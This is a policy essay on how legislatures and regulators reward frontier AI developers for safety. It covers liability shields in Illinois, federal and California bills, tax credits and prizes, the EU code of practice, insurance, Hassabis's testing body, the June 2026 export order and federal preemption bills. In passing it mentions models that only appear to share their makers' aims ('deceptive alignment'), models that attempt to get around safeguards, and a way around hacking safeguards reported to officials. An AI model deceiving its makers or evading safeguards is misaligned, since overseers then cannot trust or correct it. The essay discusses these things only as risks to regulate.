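A legislature that won't require developers to adopt a safety practice can still reward them for adopting it. In 2025 and 2026, legislators and academics proposed tax credits, public honours, preference in government contracts and protection from lawsuits. The European Union offered developers an easier way to comply with duties they already had. Some of these offers would have improved safety very little, because they rewarded developers for what they were already doing.

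### What a reward buys

A developer will accept a conditional reward if the reward is worth more to it than meeting the condition would cost. The public gains only from what the developer does beyond its existing practice. Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year on testing, and the government offers a $50 million tax credit to any developer that spends $12 million. The developer will accept, and the government will pay $50 million for $2 million of extra testing. If the government had required $55 million of testing instead, the developer would still have accepted, because the extra $45 million is less than the credit.

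A strict condition tends to attract the developers that need it least. A developer already spending $30 million would need to add only $25 million to reach $55 million, but one spending nothing would decline because the full $55 million is more than the credit. OSHA's voluntary programmes for safe workplaces have the same weakness.

### Three bills on liability

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which offered developers a large reward for meeting a weak condition. If a frontier developer published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing a model, and published a summary of its test results, it would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

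A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to have acted without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, this meant victims could sue if a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist seriously injure 99 people, but not if the terrorist injured 100.

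The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and security, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them, and no official would have checked the document. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, provided it had a similar protocol. OpenAI had already signed the European code and had a federal testing agreement, so it would probably have received the protection without changing anything.

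OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic supported a rival bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

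The advocacy group Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, as Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports. The poll is weak evidence because a campaign group ran it and phrased the question in those terms, but legislators showed no enthusiasm either. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

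Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement praising the bill's approach, because the shield was the bill's main provision. OpenAI went on to endorse SB 315, the Illinois law that requires outside audits. SB 315 passed both chambers almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

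The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered a narrower protection and required more in return. A developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's training data, tests and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including system prompts and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. It could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing.

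Outsiders would learn more about how a model works from these documents than from the frameworks most developers publish. The bill also required a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its peers, so if one company improved its card, the others could have to improve theirs or risk losing their immunity. A developer that discovered a serious new fault had 30 days to update its documents, and would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm.

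Nobody would check the documents until an injury brought them before a court. But the bill would at least leave somebody responsible, since Lummis stressed that professionals would keep their duty to verify what the AI produced, according to the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). A doctor who knows a product's weaknesses can guard against some of them, but the victims of an AI-assisted weapon can't. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors.

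California's SB 813 was the only one of the three to become law, but by then it no longer contained a liability shield. The March 2025 version would have had the state Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification would have been a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Certifiers would have had to verify that developers exercised "heightened care", a much stronger condition than the one in Illinois. But the protection was also broader, covering everyday injuries and the businesses that used a certified product.

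In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a rewrite in January 2026 removed the presumption too. TechNet, an industry group that had opposed the bill from the start, then complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

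The governor signed the final version of the bill on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. If someone later sues a developer that hired one, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

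| | Illinois SB 3444 | Federal RISE Act | California SB 813, March 2025 | California SB 813, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Publish a safety protocol and test summary; follow the protocol before release | Publish a model card and the model's instructions; warn professionals of known faults | Obtain a private certificate | None; audits are optional |
| Protection | No liability for catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | No liability for errors in professional use, unless reckless or wilful | Defence against injury and property claims, unless intentional | A court can take the audit into account |
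| Who checks | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance | Certifiers that the Attorney General designates | Auditors that a state agency designates |
| Outcome | Back in committee, May 2026 | Still in committee, mid-2026 | Amended | Law, September 2026 |

### Does a shield remove the reason to be careful?

The usual objection to such shields is that the threat of being sued is a reason to take care. California's Senate Judiciary Committee warned that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. A business using the product might even avoid investigating its dangers, so that nobody could show it had caused harm intentionally. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the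 company nor the developer.

A hypothetical example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, and courts would make it pay half the time. Its expected liability is $100 million a year. A $30 million precaution that halves the risk would cut that liability by $50 million, so the developer takes it. Its total cost is then $80 million, with $30 million for the precaution and $50 million in remaining expected liability.

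Now suppose the state offers complete protection in return for documents that cost $1 million to produce. The developer accepts and drops the precaution because it no longer saves money. The developer's costs fall from $80 million to $1 million, and the chance of a disaster doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

The state could have struck a much better bargain. The developer would have accepted any condition that cost less than $80 million. If the state had required the $30 million precaution and another $40 million of equally useful safety work, the public would have been safer than under liability alone. The victims of any disaster would still lose their compensation unless the state also required the developer to pay into a fund for them.

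Liability may be a weaker incentive in practice than in this example. A developer with $200 billion in assets can't pay for a $2 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider at most a tenth of the harm. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model caused their losses. A liability shield limited to harms far beyond a developer's means would therefore remove less deterrence than a shield for ordinary injuries, and a strict, well-checked condition for receiving it might protect the public better than the liability it replaced. But SB 3444's protection began at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay, so it would have removed liability where the threat of a lawsuit still deters them.

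Certification would not necessarily fill the gap. The Judiciary Committee feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier itself. The enacted law prevents only the most blatant conflict of interest, by forbidding payment that depends on the audit's result. Developers may still pay their auditors at market rates.

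The final version of SB 813 largely avoids the objection because it offers so little. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider whether a company met good safety standards, and the law now has much the same rule for audits. A developer may still want an audit to reassure customers or show a jury. OpenAI welcomed the law as a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

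### Tax credits, contracts and medals

Other rewards, such as those proposed in *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), leave a victim's right to sue untouched. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks Congress is unlikely to pass strict mandates while it sees AI as a race with China, but might agree to pay for safety. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good mandates, so governments should first encourage safety research.

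Arbel suggests four kinds of incentive:

- **Research:** tax credits for developers that invest in safety research.
- **Customers:** a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for people and businesses that use AI services with a safety certificate.
- **Government business:** priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for developers that lead on safety. He would also use patents to let developers earn modest royalties from safety methods that they license to everyone.
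- **Prestige:** a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, and a public leaderboard for solving safety problems.

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the law changed where they spent it. He thinks AI developers have a similar allocation problem. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

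The comparison has a serious weakness. Officials can tell whether a drug treats a rare disease by counting patients, and American law generally sets the limit at 200,000. No similar test separates safety research from research that makes a model more capable, and some research is both. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if the developer has done no specific safety work.

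He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal. He and a co-author also propose auditing companies' claims. But a developer could simply relabel work it was going to do anyway, and an auditor would find that the work was real and did improve safety. The government could waste less money by rewarding only spending above a company's past level, as the ordinary American research credit broadly does, though companies could still relabel more work each year.

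The subsidy may also be too small to change developers' behavior. If a developer spends $20 billion a year, including $400 million on safety, a 25% credit on its safety spending gives it $100 million, or 0.5% of its budget. Arbel replies that the credit only has to influence a research director who is deciding where to assign the next team or group of chips, so it doesn't need to compete with the whole budget.

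A tax credit can in principle encourage safety work, but the developer may give up much more than the credit is worth. If tax relief cuts the cost of a $100 million safety project by $25 million, but the same researchers and chips could bring in an extra $200 million by improving a product, the developer will probably still choose the product. The credit could matter for projects that are nearly worth doing already. It would do less for a developer with no taxable profits, unless the government paid it in cash.

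The customer credit could be far larger. On $20 billion of eligible sales, a 10% credit would be worth $2 billion a year to customers, enough to make an uncertified developer worry about losing them. It could also influence foreign developers that want American customers, as tax breaks for efficient appliances influenced foreign manufacturers. But while engineers can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, nobody can yet reliably measure some of the properties Arbel wants certificates to cover, such as resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its makers' aims. With so much money at stake, developers would press for a certificate they could easily obtain.

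Government contracts suit a narrower purpose. An agency buying AI for sensitive work has its own reasons to require secure, well-tested models, and it can write the tests into the contract and check the results.

Prestige costs little to award, and it may matter to researchers who can choose where to work. Arbel's evidence that it works is mixed. He cites an estimate that the benefits of the Baldrige Award, a federal prize for quality in business, were about 820 times its costs, but the agency that commissioned the estimate also runs the award. He also cites the low injury rates in OSHA's voluntary programmes, but these mostly admit workplaces that are already safer than average. He believes that companies can't fake the technical achievement needed to win a safety prize. But a developer could publish excellent research and still release a badly tested model, so a prize should depend on the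 company's safety practices for its own products as well as on its research.

### Easier compliance in Europe

The European Union's code of practice offers a more modest reward. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

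OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI objected to parts of the code, particularly the copyright rules, and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency.

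The code's reward can be small because a developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. Suppose following the code costs $20 million and proving compliance independently costs $25 million. The $5 million saving is enough to make signing worthwhile. Without the Act, refusing to sign would cost the developer nothing, so the government would have to offer more than $20 million to persuade it.

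xAI's choice is the most interesting evidence that this can work. The company did not take part in METR's pilot in early 2026, yet by signing the safety chapter it accepted outside evaluation of its most capable models in some circumstances. A signature doesn't prove that xAI has carried out the commitment. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had safety frameworks and outside testers, signing probably changed less.

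Developers would like governments to accept paperwork already prepared for other governments. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California's governor in August 2025 to recognise international and federal frameworks as a way of complying with state law. This would spare companies from describing the same tests several times, and the public loses little if the other framework is at least as strict and somebody enforces it. SB 3444 went much further by treating a developer's acceptance of the European requirements as grounds for excusing it from paying for a disaster in Illinois.

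### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could turn a distant risk of being sued into a bill that a developer pays every year. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 2% annual chance of causing a $10 billion loss, it will charge at least $200 million a year to cover it. A developer that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk could save $100 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work, because it would pay for any mistake.

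Insurance can make a developer less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. They can do so by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring their conduct, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. In some industries insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. In others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

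Trout finds that insurers can improve safety most where other incentives work badly. Frontier AI is such a case, because a catastrophe could cost more than a developer can pay, competition pushes companies to neglect safety research, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurers can do less about minor product faults, because customers already punish companies for those.

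Whether insurers would use this opportunity depends on how legislators set up the market. Trout recommends a narrow mandate requiring the few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover them all. With no rivals, it could refuse a careless developer without losing the business to a more lenient insurer. Trout would ban developers from using "pure captives", insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because these would leave the developer supervising itself. He also thinks insurance works best when the law makes developers pay for certain harms without proof of fault, or makes them the only party that victims can sue.

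A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, because all of them would share the cost of a disaster. American nuclear utilities already have one, but fair premiums would be harder to set for frontier AI, which has no long record of catastrophic losses. The insurer would also have a financial stake only in losses up to its policy limit. If it covered $10 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, it would have good reason to make disasters less likely but little reason to reduce damage beyond the first $10 billion.

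Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but has an interest in the growth of AI insurance. His conclusion is still fairly cautious, since he does not expect this kind of market to form unless a law requires it. Such a law would conflict with a liability shield. If SB 3444 had passed, developers in Illinois would have had little reason to insure against the catastrophes it covered, and insurers little reason to inspect the developers.

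## Do voluntary rules prepare the way for binding ones or delay them?

A government can ask developers to adopt a safety practice now and require it later. Supporters of this sequence expect the voluntary period to produce tests, experts and agreement about good practice, which a law can then draw on. Critics expect legislators to treat voluntary efforts as a reason to wait, and developers to shape any law that follows. Events in the United States since 2025 partly support each side.

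### From company frameworks to a federal draft

The frontier AI framework, a type of document that companies invented, is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and California made frameworks compulsory in 2025. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to California's. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft that two House members released in June 2026, copies some of these provisions almost word for word.

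California's law requires developers to publish a framework, but it contains nothing like the most demanding promise in the voluntary ones, Anthropic's original commitment to pause. It also doesn't hold weaker companies to the standard of better ones. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Legislators could agree quickly on a format that developers already used voluntarily, but the legal minimum ended up close to what the least forthcoming developer was willing to write.

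### Hassabis's plan to begin with volunteers

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to plan the move from voluntary to mandatory rules in advance. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision.

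At first, developers would choose whether to share their models with the new body, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis writes that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

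In this plan, the voluntary period would be used to try out the tests before they become compulsory, because a bad compulsory test would block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early versions, and the body would later design its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Fortune (2026) also describes a political advantage, which is that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime but might accept a body that starts out voluntary and is somewhat independent of the government.

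Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block models from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis had "no plan for what to do" once a model turned out to be dangerous. This is a good criticism of the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, and of its handling of models used only inside a company, but it is a little unfair to the later stage, when a model that failed could not be released in the American market.

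The plan also leaves open who decides that the tests are good enough to become compulsory, and when. A developer that wanted to stay in the voluntary stage could always argue that the tests weren't ready, often with good reason given the state of AI testing. Since developers would pay for the body and help write its first tests, they could probably influence the decision. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a date on which submission becomes mandatory unless an independent official finds the tests inadequate.

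Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running by the end of the year and that his talks with the administration had been positive (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The government's part in the plan has since stalled. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before it became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now intend to set up a body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

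The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. This could be useful, because the White House accord left all of this vague. But the arrangement has no step that would make the rules mandatory. If Congress later adopts the authority's standards, developers will have set the qualifications for their own auditors.

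### Building expertise before writing rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a different argument for waiting. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Winter and Bullock reason that AI systems might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would make them safer. They argue that some government oversight will be unavoidable if these systems arrive. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

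Under this approach, taxpayers rather than developers bear nearly all the cost. Winter and Bullock think a measure would be worth its price even if the money had a 95% chance of being wasted. Their example of regulating too early is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

The argument supports delaying detailed rules, but it doesn't support relying on developers' goodwill, because officials need information that developers may not volunteer. Officials also learn to regulate partly by doing it. Bullock's later article defends the House draft on these grounds. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and make it responsible for licensing auditors and writing rules for them. Even if the first audits achieved little, the agency would gain staff and experience to use when stricter rules became necessary. A modest compelling rule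 can therefore prepare the way for stricter ones.

### The campaign against state laws

Critics of starting with voluntary rules can point to repeated federal attempts to replace binding state laws with little or nothing. In 2025 a provision in the president's main tax and spending bill would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

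President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

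An executive order can't repeal a state law, and some Republicans objected to this one as strongly as Democrats did. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said his state would continue to regulate AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several steps in carrying out the order had also stalled by May, including the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

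The campaign has done little so far to stop frontier safety laws. California's took effect, and Illinois passed a stricter one. But in May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 act mainly concerned algorithmic bias, and businesses had objected to it for years, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

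Technology companies want one national standard partly because so many states are passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The complaint that state laws conflict is much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have acted and their transparency rules are nearly the same.

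Preemption would also weaken the regulatory threat that encourages voluntary steps, since for frontier developers most of that threat has come from the states.

### Do weak rules use up political will?

Even without preemption, a weak rule could make a strong one harder to pass. Campaigning for a modest bill takes time that could be spent on an ambitious one. Once the modest bill passes, legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask for time to see how the new law works. In the experiments on private regulation described earlier, modest voluntary programmes made people less keen on strict rules, which suggests that this danger is real.

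The usual reply is that weak rules reveal warning signs. If developers must publish test results and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to learn of an alarming discovery and demand stronger rules. A first law may also make legislators more comfortable with a second, but the psychological evidence for this second idea is poor. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues reviewed studies of whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, and found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. These studies also concern individuals answering requests, which is not much like a legislature passing laws.

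Events in 2026 better support the first part of the reply, because a developer's voluntary disclosure helped produce a proposal for binding rules. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill displacing state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. According to Bullock, senior officials who had dismissed security concerns about AI also began to take them seriously.

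Weak legal duties did less to expose the warning signs. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and California's law did not require a report. But there is no sign that the state laws have ended demand for regulation. Illinois passed its audit requirement within a year of California dropping a similar one. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills.

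A weak rule is most harmful when it also forbids stronger ones. A state that has passed a modest law can pass a better one the next year, unless Congress has taken away its power to do so. The scope of preemption may therefore matter more than any individual duty in the federal bills.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models, although Congress had never created a power for this purpose. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer.

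The order did not mention American users. Anthropic cut them off too, saying this was the only way to ensure that it complied, presumably because it couldn't check every customer's nationality. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit the models' use for hacking, but the letter gave no details, which would make the fault hard to fix.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the episode the first known use of export control powers of this kind. The order had a plausible legal basis. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without public consultation.

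The rules fitted the case badly, though. Harvard Law Review notes that the department cited a provision about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from all countries. It adds that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. R Street Institute objects that export controls depend on physical checkpoints, where officials can track goods by serial number, and software doesn't pass through them.

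Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to release the models again, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after further negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. The threat of another directive had evidently made OpenAI cooperate, even though an executive order Trump had signed less than two weeks before the Anthropic directive expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

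This weakens the assumption that postponing a law leaves developers free to choose, because officials can improvise compulsion in the meantime. The government acted very quickly, and a few hours may have mattered if the danger was as serious as it believed. But other developers had no published standard for what would get a model withdrawn, and Anthropic had no hearing before it had to act. Developers that have seen a rival's product disabled may also be less willing to announce how dangerous their own models are.

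### What the federal bills ask and offer

All the main proposals in Congress offer developers something in return for new duties. The table sets out the terms.

| Proposal | What developers must do | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June 2026 | Publish a frontier AI framework, report incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk), and have an audit every six months | States can't regulate AI development for three years |
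| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Report incidents within 72 hours; larger developers also publish frameworks and have audits; obey emergency orders | States can't add duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting; emergency orders follow a set procedure |
| Senate draft, September | Design models to prevent catastrophe, show that precautions are reasonable, and admit government auditors | States can't enforce laws on certain AI risks; developers can challenge a blocked release in court |
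| Rewritten FRONTIER Act, outline of 19 November | As in July, plus wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI that improves AI | Only weaker state laws give way |

The Great American AI Act would require more of the largest developers than any state law does. Auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a violation could cost $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework proposed so far, but that it has gaps. Developers might not have to act on an auditor's findings. The draft also protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law, so someone who reported a dangerous experiment that broke no federal law would not be protected.

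Bullock nevertheless concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because in return it would free developers from any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. No court has interpreted that phrase. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a court might strike down a state law on chatbots and children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft would also stop states from responding to whatever AI can do by 2029. Bullock would accept a narrower exchange in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject.

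The FRONTIER Act came closer to that exchange. It would displace state rules in only three areas and leave states free to protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The five or so largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

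Its main new feature is an emergency power that resembles a properly designed version of the June order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer would get a prompt hearing at which the government had to prove its case. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. After what happened to Anthropic, developers might value that protection as much as relief from state law. Officials could still try to justify an export order on other grounds, however.

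The bill has serious omissions. It provides no money for the new office that would run the system, no power to demand documents, and none of the draft's whistleblower protections. If a court struck down the disclosure duties as a violation of free speech, the bill would not restore the state laws it had displaced.

The Senate draft would go furthest in compelling developers. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated it. Companies would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe, and the government could stop the release of an unsafe model. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed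 about who should run the safety tests and had published no text.

Trahan's November outline changes the bargain most. It proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it protects people better than the federal one. Developers would get a common minimum but could still face stricter rules in California or New York. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but counts only events that injure someone, while the federal law allows 72 hours and counts near misses. Each law is stricter in one respect, and a company could spend years in court arguing that the federal one should prevail.

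### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

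Obernolte had hoped the House would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a package combining it with related bills (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Two Democrats and a Republican have published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets will have to start again.

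A stricter bill now has a better chance of passing the House, but the president could still veto it. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Republicans who want uniform rules have little reason to vote for a bill that keeps stronger state laws, and the developers who lobby them have little reason to support one. If Congress remains deadlocked, the states will probably keep legislating first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and each could copy or improve on the Illinois audit law before Congress agrees on a bill.
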